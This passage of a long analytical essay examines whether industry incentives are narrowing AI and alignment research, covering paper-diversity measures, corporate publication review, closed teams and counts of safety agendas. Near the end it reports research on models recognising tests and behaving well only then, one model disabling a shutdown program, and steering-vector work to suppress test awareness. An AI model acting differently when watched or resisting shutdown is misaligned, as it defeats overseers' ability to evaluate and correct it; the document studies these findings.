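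Bernstein's results suggest that this might protect long-term research, but it does not protect the company from its rivals. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic tells investors it will not unilaterally slow its development of frontier models, and that most such measures would have to cover the whole industry.

### How varied AI papers became

Company finances show only what firms can afford. To see what researchers were working on, Klinger and colleagues collected 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted to a public repository by August 2020. They counted as AI research about 89,000 papers that scientists had filed under four AI headings, plus papers from other fields that used AI terms unusually often. A program grouped words that tended to occur together, such as "students", "course" and "education", into 750 topics. After dropping 193 topics that were too vague or hard to interpret,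 they could estimate how much of each year's research was about each remaining topic.

They then measured diversity in three ways:

- Balance depends on how evenly research is divided between topics.
- The Weitzman measure depends on how different the topics are from each other. Two topics are close together if they often appear in the same paper.
- The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

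A small example shows how these can differ. Suppose a field has three topics. Image and video recognition are close together, at a distance of 0.2, while logic is 0.9 from both. Over a year, logic's share of the research halves.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images | 40% | 45% |
| Video | 40% | 45% |
| Logic | 20% | 10% |
| Balance (1 minus the sum of the squared shares) | 0.640 | 0.585 |
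| Rao-Stirling | 0.176 | 0.122 |
| Weitzman | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Balance falls by 9%. Rao-Stirling diversity falls by 31%, because the topic that shrank was the one least like the others. Weitzman diversity does not change, because at least one researcher still works on logic.

In the real data, the balance and Rao-Stirling measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stayed flat from 2017. The Weitzman measure also levelled off, but at a different time. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of choosing AI papers, a different program for finding topics, and equal numbers of papers from each year. Diversity again rose and then stagnated, and in some versions it fell.

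By 2020, AI research had stopped becoming more varied, but the evidence that it had become less varied was patchy. The field was also growing so quickly that a topic could lose share and still gain people. Researchers had posted 60% of the AI papers in the collection since 2018. Variety of topics is also different from exploration, because a team can do routine work on an unpopular subject, and two papers about language models can test very different ideas.

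Klinger and colleagues also compared company research with other research by repeatedly drawing samples of 1,000 papers posted after 2015. Papers with company authors were less varied on every version of every measure. Companies did relatively more work on recommendation systems, advertising and hardware for deep learning, and relatively less on health and on the legal and ethical side of AI.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. The researchers examined 188 organisations that had each published at least 75 AI papers, using data from 2018 to 2020 and adjusting for how much each one published. Companies' research was narrower in 15 of 18 estimates, but judging by the reported t-values, only five of those were statistically significant by the usual standard. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie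 Mellon. The wish to sell products is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason, though many researchers at these universities also worked with or for companies.

Most organisations seemed, if anything, to be researching a slightly broader range of topics over those three years, while the range across the whole field stayed the same. Klinger and colleagues point out that this could happen if different organisations were all taking up the same topics.

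In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. If company research is narrower than university research, this shift narrows the field even if no company or university changes what it studies.

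The data in both studies end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they do not cover how the commercial competition that followed affected research. Later papers are also harder to interpret, because companies have become more selective about what they publish.

### Publication review

AI companies once published a lot of their research, and Klinger and colleagues list several reasons. Publishing helped them recruit. New techniques were worth more to companies that already had the data and computers to use them. The big technology companies mostly sold different products, so they had less to fear from sharing their work. That last reason mostly no longer applies, now that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all trying to build the best general-purpose models. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish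 around 2022, as they turned their research into products.

A former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, told Transformer that the company had an "enormous apparatus" for reviewing publications. Policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he said, because nobody wants to spend months on work they won't be able to publish.

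Review can have this effect without anyone rejecting a paper. Suppose a researcher who wants to publish has to choose between two projects. The first has a 50% chance of success, but reviewers would clear it only 50% of the time. The second has a 40% chance of success, and reviewers would clear it 90% of the time. The first has a 25% chance of publication and the second 36%, so the researcher picks the second, even though it is less likely to succeed.

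Alignment research may suffer more than most, because a study of how a company's model deceives users makes the company look bad even if the study goes well. A former researcher told Transformer that at OpenAI "there's a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides.

These accounts all come from former employees of one company. Some review is also reasonable, since a paper can reveal how to misuse a model. And secrecy doesn't necessarily reduce exploration, because a researcher whose employer doesn't care about publications might be free to work on a strange idea for years. But few people outside the company would learn of the idea, so other researchers couldn't build on it or find its mistakes.

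Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that there was still room for research with no obvious commercial use while he was there. He remembered being "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side as the company grew, but thought this would probably be different now.

### Microsoft's AI Frontiers

John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped set up AI Frontiers, has made the clearest recent complaint about a company giving up exploratory research. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* dates the group to October 2023 and describes it as a "mission-driven lab" within Microsoft Research, Microsoft's long-established research arm.

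Langford (2026) explains in *The End of AI Frontiers* that he and his colleagues wanted to fix the usual way of working there, in which a researcher with a clever idea could no longer develop it far alone. Other laboratories moved faster, and one person could not build strong enough versions of the existing methods to show that a new one was better. This supports Patel in his disagreement with Sutskever about how much computing power an unusual idea needs. Even the new group, with about 50 people, was often badly short of computing power.

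Much of the group's work was practical, such as AutoGen, which helps several AI agents work together, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. Langford and some colleagues in New York were looking for more fundamental improvements, including a new version of the transformer. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), small models of this kind matched or nearly matched standard ones trained on about 50% more text.

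In early September 2026, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI, a much larger division that builds the company's models. Langford writes that the division's leaders, who had come from the start-up Inflection, believed in "scaling, and aggressively not research". Most of the effort in such a division goes into gathering and refining data. He found new positions for his staff as best he could and then left. He believes the other founding leaders of AI Frontiers reached much the same conclusion.

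Microsoft has given a different account of the group's future. On its web page for AI Frontiers, updated on 14 September, it says that the laboratory joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models there. The update came almost two months before Langford published his post, so it was not a reply to him. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict because, as EconoTimes points out, Langford may have meant only the group he helped to organise when he called AI Frontiers "over", and not everything that Microsoft still does under that name.

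Langford acknowledges some arguments for the move. He accepts that combining two AI organisations could have made sense, and he knew of at least four separate efforts to build software for creating models, three of them outside his group's shared code. He also concedes that bigger models make better predictions and that returns from scaling are far more predictable than returns from research.

A less predictable return can still be larger, however. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on training models, and a research team has a one in ten chance of finding a way to cut that by a third. On average the team's work is worth about $330 million, or more than $6 million for each member of a group of 50. The more a company spends on computing, the more such a team is worth, which is the effect of size that Klepper described. Langford makes a similar argument when he asks what it would be worth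 to halve the cost of training and running models.

Even a company that cares only about costs has reason to fund some exploratory research. But its managers may doubt that methods that work on small models will work on very large ones, and an expensive test that fails is harder to defend than another data centre. They may also worry about falling behind rivals while they run the test.

Langford decided not to go back to Microsoft Research, partly because he saw no way to get his work used. He had been unable to get new ideas seriously considered even inside Microsoft AI, and he expected to do worse from further away. Xerox's researchers had the same difficulty with headquarters. He also felt the company had broken an unwritten deal under which researchers who did good work could expect good things to happen.

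This is one person's account of a decision he strongly disliked, but he saw the move from the inside and included facts that weaken his own case.

### AlphaFold and Google DeepMind

In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Moon's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (2026) linked the decision in its headline to the company's focus on Gemini.

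Randolph (2026) argues in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the project had largely done its job. DeepMind began work on AlphaFold in 2018. Two years later, it dominated a contest in which researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said at the time that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. He told Randolph that the break-up was not surprising, since DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly show whether it had succeeded. It had succeeded, he said, and the question was what to work on next.

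Researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work, and the public database and prediction service remain available. Scientists still have much to discover, including how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. But when a company breaks up a team that has solved its main problem, it may be ending a period of refinement, and could even free people to explore something new.

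The effect on exploration depends on what the team's members did next. Some moved to other projects at Google and some to Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that DeepMind launched. Others left, and Jumper announced in June that he was going to Anthropic. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year before.

Other changes at DeepMind are harder to explain as the result of a finished task. On 5 August Hassabis moved from chief to chair, a role with fewer management duties, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over as chief. The next day, according to The Business Times, staff learned that some teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google itself. In April, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of employees that DeepMind needed to move faster, and he had been urging important AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. The newspaper's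 article, a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development, describes the changes as a further loss of the independence DeepMind had when Google bought it in 2014.

Google was responding to strong rivals, so its decision fits poorly with the idea that companies narrow their research once an industry has settled. It looks more like the research that threatened firms do to regain a lost advantage. Under March's theory of contests, Google should have chosen differently, because a company that has fallen behind many rivals is unlikely to win with a slightly better version of the leader's product.

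AlphaFold also had a blind test that everyone accepted, which most alignment research lacks. DeepMind's managers would find a project without such a test much harder to defend when someone wanted its staff for Gemini.

### Meta's research laboratory

Meta's laboratory for open-ended work, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), went through similar changes a year earlier. Joelle Pineau, who led it, announced her departure in April 2025. That summer Meta hired researchers from its rivals at great expense for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which also absorbed FAIR. In October the company cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at FAIR but none in the new group building its most advanced models. Managers said smaller teams could make decisions faster.

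Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR in 2013, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company. He had long argued that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence, and his position had become awkward as Meta invested more and more in them. He wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He said Meta would be a partner of the new company.

The cuts and LeCun's departure fit the worry about narrowing better than the end of AlphaFold does, because LeCun's approach had not yet succeeded or failed. But they do not suggest that Meta had become complacent and resistant to change, since it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and spending more on AI than ever.

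### Researchers who leave

When a company drops a line of research, somebody else may continue it. On the same day that Google announced its new leadership, four of its best-known researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, said they were leaving to found Discovery Loop (Kumar, 2026, *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*). They want AI systems to run thousands of scientific experiments at once, and are also interested in using AI to build more powerful AI. Several venture capital firms and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are funding the work.

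Alphabet may therefore benefit from their work even though it doesn't appear in lists of Google's own projects. Their venture is one of at least three new ones, along with Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and LeCun's company, whose well-known founders left large AI companies, or companies they had helped start, to do research. The funding these ventures have received is another sign that the industry is still young.

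The move could even increase exploration. A team at Google has to share computers with Gemini and justify its use of them, while a new company with its own money can pursue one idea until the money runs out. The researchers who stay may also become freer to disagree with each other once a dominant figure has left, though they lose an experienced colleague.

But start-ups replace only some of what large companies drop. Dean was Google's 30th employee and helped design the systems its search engine ran on, so investors had decades of evidence that he could build valuable things. A 26-year-old with an equally strange idea has no such record. Langford notes that the members of AI Frontiers will not offer internships in the coming year, and closing a group like that removes a place where younger people could have built a record.

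Investors also prefer some kinds of exploration to others. Discovery Loop plans to apply "massive computational scale", the approach the large companies already favour, to a new purpose. LeCun's venture is a bigger departure from current methods. Both could make their investors very rich if they succeed, unlike most theoretical work on alignment.

Some departures add no variety to the field because the researcher moves between large companies with much the same goals. Jumper's move from Google to Anthropic is one example, and a language-model researcher's move from OpenAI to Meta would be another. A count of departures would not distinguish these moves from LeCun's.

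News reports also give a distorted picture of how much research is ending. Suppose the large AI companies have 200 research groups between them, and every year they close ten and open ten. Reporters could write ten accurate stories a year about closures, and anyone who read them all would think corporate research was collapsing. Reporters seldom write about the 190 groups that carry on, or about a new group of five people until it has built something.

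Outsiders can also overestimate how much research continues, because companies often wind it down without announcing it. Many AlphaFold researchers had moved on more than a year before the Financial Times reported the team's break-up, and during that time an outsider would probably have counted the team as intact. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide staff and computing power between their main models and other research.

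## What alignment researchers work on

Several people have tried to count alignment researchers from the outside. Their figures show that unconventional agendas are a small part of the field, but are too rough to show whether those agendas have gained or lost researchers.

### The size of the field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety research has the equivalent of about 600 people working full time, up from about 300 in 2022. Non-technical work, such as policy, grew faster, from about 100 to 500. Technical research therefore doubled while its share of the field fell from 75% to 55%. Similarly, unconventional agendas could have kept all their people since 2022 and still lost half their share of technical research.

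The totals come from a list of organisations and a guess at the staff of each, so they depend on which organisations the author had heard of. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* named some missing organisations that the author had never come across. The estimate for one research group, Epoch, dropped from ten people to four in the comments on the original count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022).

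A bigger problem is deciding who counts as an alignment researcher. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, its name for adjusting a model until its outputs improve. Most of them are at large companies, on the teams that train models after the initial stage. Including them would make 600 much too low for the whole field, while excluding them leaves out the most common kind of alignment work at those companies.

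### Small agendas and large ones

The *Shallow review*, published every year since 2023, lists research agendas and roughly estimates how many people work on each. The table compares the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* with the 2025 edition for ten agendas that both describe in similar terms.

| Agenda | What researchers do | People, 2024 | People, 2025 | Papers and posts listed, 2025 |
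|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Unconventional* | | | | |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Design systems whose plans or code come with formal guarantees | 10–50 | 10–100 | 5 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Study the brain circuits behind social and moral instincts | 1 | 1–5 | 6 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Look for a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Natural abstractions | Investigate whether different minds arrive at the same concepts | 1–10 | 1–10 | 10 |
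| Heuristic explanations | Explain a network's behaviour formally, to predict rare and extreme outputs | 1–10 | 1–10 | 5 |
| *Mainstream* | | | | |
| Iterative alignment | Train models until their outputs improve | 1,000+ | 500+ | 18 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | 100+ | 100+ | 34 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out what the parts of a network compute | 100+ | 100–200 | 33 |
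| Sparse coding | Split a network's internal activity into features that people can recognise | 10–50 | 50–100 | 44 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models, or provoke them into misbehaving | 10–50 | 100+ | 57 |

Reverse engineering is listed here as a mainstream agenda because nearly every funder supports it. Its entry also includes many projects that do not try to recover a network's whole algorithm.

The editors spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. They used only public information and admit they are specialists in almost none of it, so their ranges are wide. The five unconventional agendas add up to between 16 and 74 people in 2024 and between 16 and 128 in 2025. The true number could have grown eightfold or fallen by more than three quarters.

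Among the mainstream agendas, the estimates for sparse coding and red-teaming clearly rose. The apparent halving of the estimate for iterative alignment is little evidence of a decline, because both figures are minimums and a team of 1,100 would be consistent with both.

The unconventional agendas' share of researchers is easier to estimate than their total size. The five mainstream agendas had at least 850 people in 2025, without correcting for people listed under two headings. The five unconventional ones therefore had at most about 13% of the people in the table, and possibly less than 2%.

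If we count papers and posts instead, the unconventional agendas account for 32 of 218, or 15%. This share is higher because the company teams that train models publish little for their size. The 2025 edition lists 18 papers and posts for the 500 or more people in iterative alignment, and ten for the ten or fewer people in natural abstractions. Counting publications therefore tends to make theory look bigger than it is.

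Very small agendas are also easy to overlook. The 2024 edition originally left out brain-like AGI safety. Steve Byrnes, the only researcher credited with it, pointed this out in a comment, and the editors put it back. Without that comment, anyone comparing the editions would have concluded that work on the agenda had stopped and later resumed.

Other agendas disappeared from the list between 2024 and 2025 and have not returned. One was a plan to give an AI system a fully mathematical definition of its goal and have it work out what that goal implies. It had between one and ten people and $55,000 of announced funding. The researchers may have stopped or published nothing in 2025, or the editors may have filed their work under another heading.

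The lists also contain other kinds of mistakes. A commenter on the 2025 edition reported that the entry for AE Studio, a company that tries out neglected ideas, gave invented titles for three of its outputs, although the links were correct. The 2024 edition leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto, which is a more serious problem for our question.

### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best.

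Improving human feedback accounted for 31 papers and interpretability for 19. Another ten were about robustness, which means keeping a model reliable on unusual inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations. That left 11 papers for everything else:

- three on power-seeking
- three on honesty
- two on making models forget dangerous knowledge
- two on "safety by design"
- one on model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait so that they can study it

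There were none on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other or on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

Safety by design is the closest of these categories to the unconventional agendas. It includes agent foundations, guaranteed-safe AI and attempts to model AI closely on the human brain, and it made up 2.5% of the papers. The other categories also include some work that is not routine. Interpretability made up almost a quarter of the papers, although much of it had no immediate use in a product. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this large share may have more to do with Anthropic's particular history and values than with companies' general incentives.

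The biggest category also mixes different kinds of work, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies already relied on, and debate between AI systems, which was mostly not ready to use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the techniques that would produce useful results sooner and more reliably. If they did, exploratory work could decline within the category while its total number of papers kept rising.

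Since companies keep some research private, the study also considered what they stood to gain from each area. It looked at their reputation, at regulation, and at whether the research would make their products more useful. Three areas had few papers and seemed unlikely to become much more attractive:

- Safety by design: It is a long-term bet that would do little for current products, at least while existing methods keep improving with more computing power. Nobody has a well-researched alternative to deep learning either.
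- Model organisms: News that a company had built a deceptive model on purpose might alarm people. If the company's products later did something similar, its own research could help someone prove that it had been negligent.
- Interacting AI systems: When systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be hard to say who is to blame. Each company then has less reason to prevent it. On the other hand, companies that sell AI agents will want them to work well with others.

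None of these reasons depends on the age of the industry.

Later figures allow a partial check on these forecasts. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on control if outsiders showed it was promising. They then knew of only one paper that used "control" in this sense. The 2025 edition of the *Shallow review* lists 22 papers and posts on control, and people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now work on it.

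Research close to model organisms also grew quickly. In 2025 researchers began studying "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it misbehave in many other ways, and they published 17 papers and posts on it that year. Philanthropists funded some of this work, which fits the study's warning that the area might progress slowly if left to the companies.

The counts are not fully reliable. An error in the code made the first version of the study miss some relevant papers. The count of zero for interacting systems is also misleading, because DeepMind had published a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. The search missed such work for reasons such as how a title was worded or where the first author worked.

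### A different kind of narrowing

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reused some of Delaney's data and extended the count to March 2025. It covered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five companies and six American universities. A language model sorted the papers into eight subjects. Each institution got credit for its share of a paper's authors, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there.

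A study of company and university papers found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while interest in bias had waned. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance or with harms such as misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. None of the papers examined whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them.

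Strauss and colleagues think companies pay too much attention to the model and too little to what happens once people use it. They blame commercial incentives and also a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. They see alignment as the crowded part of the field, so the narrowing they describe is different from the one that concerns people who worry that unconventional agendas are losing room.

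The data cannot show whether alignment research itself became less exploratory, because all alignment research goes into one category. The study's search of the main database also used terms such as "language model" and "transformer", so it would have missed a theoretical paper about agents that used none of these terms. The study left out independent non-profits, except for papers their researchers co-wrote with someone at a listed institution.

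In the study, about 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities', which is one reason to doubt that commercial pressure simply displaces safety research. But the number of papers seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because it had started keeping more of its results from competitors.

### Teams that closed and teams that opened

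The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was for years one of the main supporters of agent foundations. By the end of 2024 it had turned to policy. Delaney and colleagues report that it had grown pessimistic about such research producing significant results in time. The 2024 edition of the *Shallow review* put MIRI's agent foundations work in a "graveyard" of inactive projects.

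A short time horizon explains MIRI's decision better than the maturing of the industry does, because slow methods are unlikely to produce results in time. MIRI had no product or competitors, so a maturing industry would have put little commercial pressure on it.

Some of MIRI's researchers continued their work elsewhere. The 2025 edition lists ten papers and posts on agent foundations but doesn't estimate how many people wrote them. Others stepped in to support the learning-theoretic agenda, which MIRI had helped to fund, and about three people continued to work on it.

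OpenAI also disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. The team had planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then to align that system. In 2023 it had perhaps 30 people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left the company.

What happened to the team's research is less clear. The editors listed only the name "Superalignment" as dead. A reader of the 2024 edition objected that the press had reported the end of the whole team, and added that Leike had said OpenAI was failing to provide the promised computing power even before the team ended. A contributor to the review replied that relevant work continued in another OpenAI team, Alignment Science, and the reader agreed that the agenda was still being pursued.

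One idea associated with Superalignment was to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as practice for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. An estimated 10 to 50 people worked on this in 2024, and 2 to 20 in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the apparent decline may not be real.

OpenAI also closed a team called AGI Readiness. These closures are better evidence that a company can withdraw support from long-term safety research than that OpenAI displaced unconventional work. Superalignment had been promised so much computing power that it was for a while one of the best-supported safety projects in the world.

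Counting OpenAI's safety staff might not have revealed any of this. The company's Safety Systems team had about 80 people in 2024, but many of them worked on stopping models from using offensive language or infringing copyright.

New groups have taken up theory. Dovetail, which tries to put ideas from agent foundations into mathematical form, had an average of two people in 2024. Timaeus, with ten or more, studies how structures form inside a network during training. By 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute had five to ten people working on proofs that a safety method would succeed if it had enough good data, training time and network capacity.

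The British government has also put £59 million into guaranteed-safe AI through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. That is a very large sum for unconventional alignment research, where Dovetail's announced funding was $60,000, and it makes guaranteed-safe AI the strongest case of an unconventional agenda that has grown. But it does not replace what MIRI did, because a researcher who wants to know what an agent is may have little to contribute to a programme that aims to certify the behaviour of particular systems.

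### Who decides what is exploratory

The 2025 edition of the *Shallow review* lists 772 papers and posts under its research headings, some of them perhaps more than once. Half are about interpretability or evaluations. The share that is exploratory depends on which headings we include:

| What counts as exploratory | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Theory and "safety by construction", which includes guaranteed-safe AI and brain-like AGI safety | 78 | 10% |
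| All of these, plus work on groups of AI systems and the people around them | 140 | 18% |
| All of these, plus reverse engineering | 173 | 22% |

The share more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, although no researcher has done anything differently.

Other people would divide the field differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at a Berkeley centre for AI safety, groups reinforcement learning from human feedback with methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. A count of the work in that group would combine a standard industrial technique with more academic research. The author warns that the scheme is probably biased towards familiar subjects.

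The heading a project falls under is also a poor guide to how uncertain its result is. Emergent misalignment, for example, is one of the newest subjects in the catalogue, and it came from experiments on ordinary language models.

Even so, the data are good enough for a rough estimate of the share of work that is unconventional at a given moment. Under every definition in the table, it is less than a quarter of what researchers publish, and the share of researchers doing it is probably smaller. The data don't show the total amount of unconventional work, or how the share or the amount has changed. The share has more likely fallen than risen since 2022, because the field doubled and MIRI left, while most of the small theoretical agendas seem to have stayed about the same size. But that would be wrong if a few dozen people had joined guaranteed-safe AI.

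The success of an unconventional agenda can also make exploration appear to decline. In 2023, about ten people worked on control, all at one non-profit, Redwood Research. Once the large companies took it up, control no longer counted as unconventional, so a count of people working on unconventional agendas would fall by about ten. To avoid this, a study would have to list the unconventional agendas in a given year and follow the people working on them, whatever became of their ideas.

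## Why interpretability teams changed course

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from their original goal of reverse-engineering a neural network completely. DeepMind's team announced its new course on 1 December 2025, and Anthropic's did so on 3 December 2026. This is the biggest recent change in interpretability, but a count of researchers would miss it because both teams still study what happens inside neural networks. Both gave their reasons publicly, which makes this the clearest recent case of a long-range safety agenda giving way to nearer-term work.

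### The original aim

Engineers write the program that trains a neural network, but the network's abilities come from the training itself, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody needs to know how the finished network produces those outputs. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, calls it surprising that nobody really knows how large language models work inside.

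Researchers hoped to reverse-engineer models from the numbers inside them, as a programmer might do with a program whose source code is lost. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this as the main long-term aim of Anthropic's team.

Ordinary testing cannot rule out deception, because a model might recognise the tests and behave well only during them. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, recalls the old hope that researchers could fully reverse-engineer a model and then say for sure that it contained no deception. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still saw a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand AI systems before those systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

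This was plainly exploratory research, since nobody could know beforehand whether a network would come apart into pieces that make sense to people.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons, the obvious pieces to start with, rarely represent a single concept. A model uses far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

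A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate these patterns:

1. Researchers feed text to the model and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers.
2. The autoencoder converts this list into a longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero for any given piece of text.
3. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the few features that are active.
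4. Training penalises it for rebuilding them badly and for using too many features.

A common version of the method minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …), where x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version and f₁, f₂ and so on are the features. A larger λ penalises features more heavily, so the autoencoder uses fewer of them. People then read the texts that activate each feature and name it. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, which describes the wider family of methods, gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of concepts that researchers might find.

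For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three patterns: Paris at (1, 0), friendship at (0, 1) and screwdrivers at (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' activations are (3, 4), three units of Paris and four of friendship reconstruct them exactly, but so do five units of screwdrivers. Training favors the smaller total, so the autoencoder uses five units of screwdrivers rather than seven units of Paris and friendship. If the text was about two friends in Paris, that explanation is wrong even though the autoencoder's score is perfect. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but a good score still doesn't guarantee that the features are the ones the model uses.

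DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team judged its progress by how well an autoencoder reconstructed the model's activity with a given number of features. They designed versions that scored better. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but they did not know what a slightly better one would let them do.

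So the teams began trying autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a detector built from a few understandable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. One study did find autoencoders better at detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English. Autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget chosen knowledge. According to Nanda, when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, much simpler tools work better than autoencoders.

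Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what to look for. For example, they helped researchers discover that models track whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing, and uncover a goal that someone else had secretly trained into a model. Given these results, Nanda and colleagues still saw some use for the technique, but they cut back their work on it because it did not seem useful enough to justify the effort the whole field was spending on it.

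They also came to doubt that they could fully reverse-engineer a network. Researchers who trained larger autoencoders kept finding new concepts in the error left by smaller ones. The team's best guess is that a network has some prominent structure that people can read, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Understanding the prominent part could be very useful, but researchers could not use it to prove that a model was free of deception, because the deception might be in the tail.

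### Proxy tasks and the two-week limit

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a step that would help things go well when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It then looks for a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models. Success on that task would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star.

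A proxy task can test how well researchers understand a model. In the secret-goal experiment, researchers who had not taken part in the training had to find out what the goal was. A simpler task is to change a suspected cause inside a model and see whether the suspected effect changes too.

Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. For example, they wanted to know why some models resisted being shut down. In their test, a model working through maths problems was told that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown, and sometimes it disabled the shutdown program. The team read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always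 complied.

Proxy tasks can also mislead, as the insurers' crash test did when carmakers strengthened only the side of the car it tested. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model thinks something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss real strategic deception.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this scheme. They should start somewhere that looks important for several reasons, such as the behaviour of a recent model, and then explore freely for a fixed period (DeepMind's team aims for two weeks). At the end, they look for a proxy task that their discoveries help with. If they don't find one, the team suggests extending the time at most once, although it accepts that slow subjects, such as new network designs, need longer.

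A limit like this favours ideas that show promise quickly. In a year, a researcher could try 26 ideas for two weeks each, or four ideas for three months each. If one idea in 20 is good and this becomes clear within two weeks, the researcher will find an average of 1.3 good ideas a year with two-week trials and 0.2 with three-month trials. If good ideas take three months to show any promise, the researcher will find none with two-week trials.

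Nanda and colleagues admit that they may be sacrificing breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much this matters. They want some of the field to keep doing research out of pure curiosity. But they suspect that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that people more often persist too long with a bad idea than give up too soon on a good one.

### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

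The team's favourite example came from Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When Anthropic ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0%. This happened because the model, though not perfectly aligned, had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well in them.

Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic found a way to suppress this awareness:

1. They gave the model contrasting prompts, such as one telling it that it was in a test and one telling it that it was talking to a real user.
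2. They recorded the model's internal activity for each and subtracted one from the other. The difference, known as a steering vector, roughly represents the thought of being in a test.
3. They ran the alignment tests again while subtracting this vector from the model's activity.

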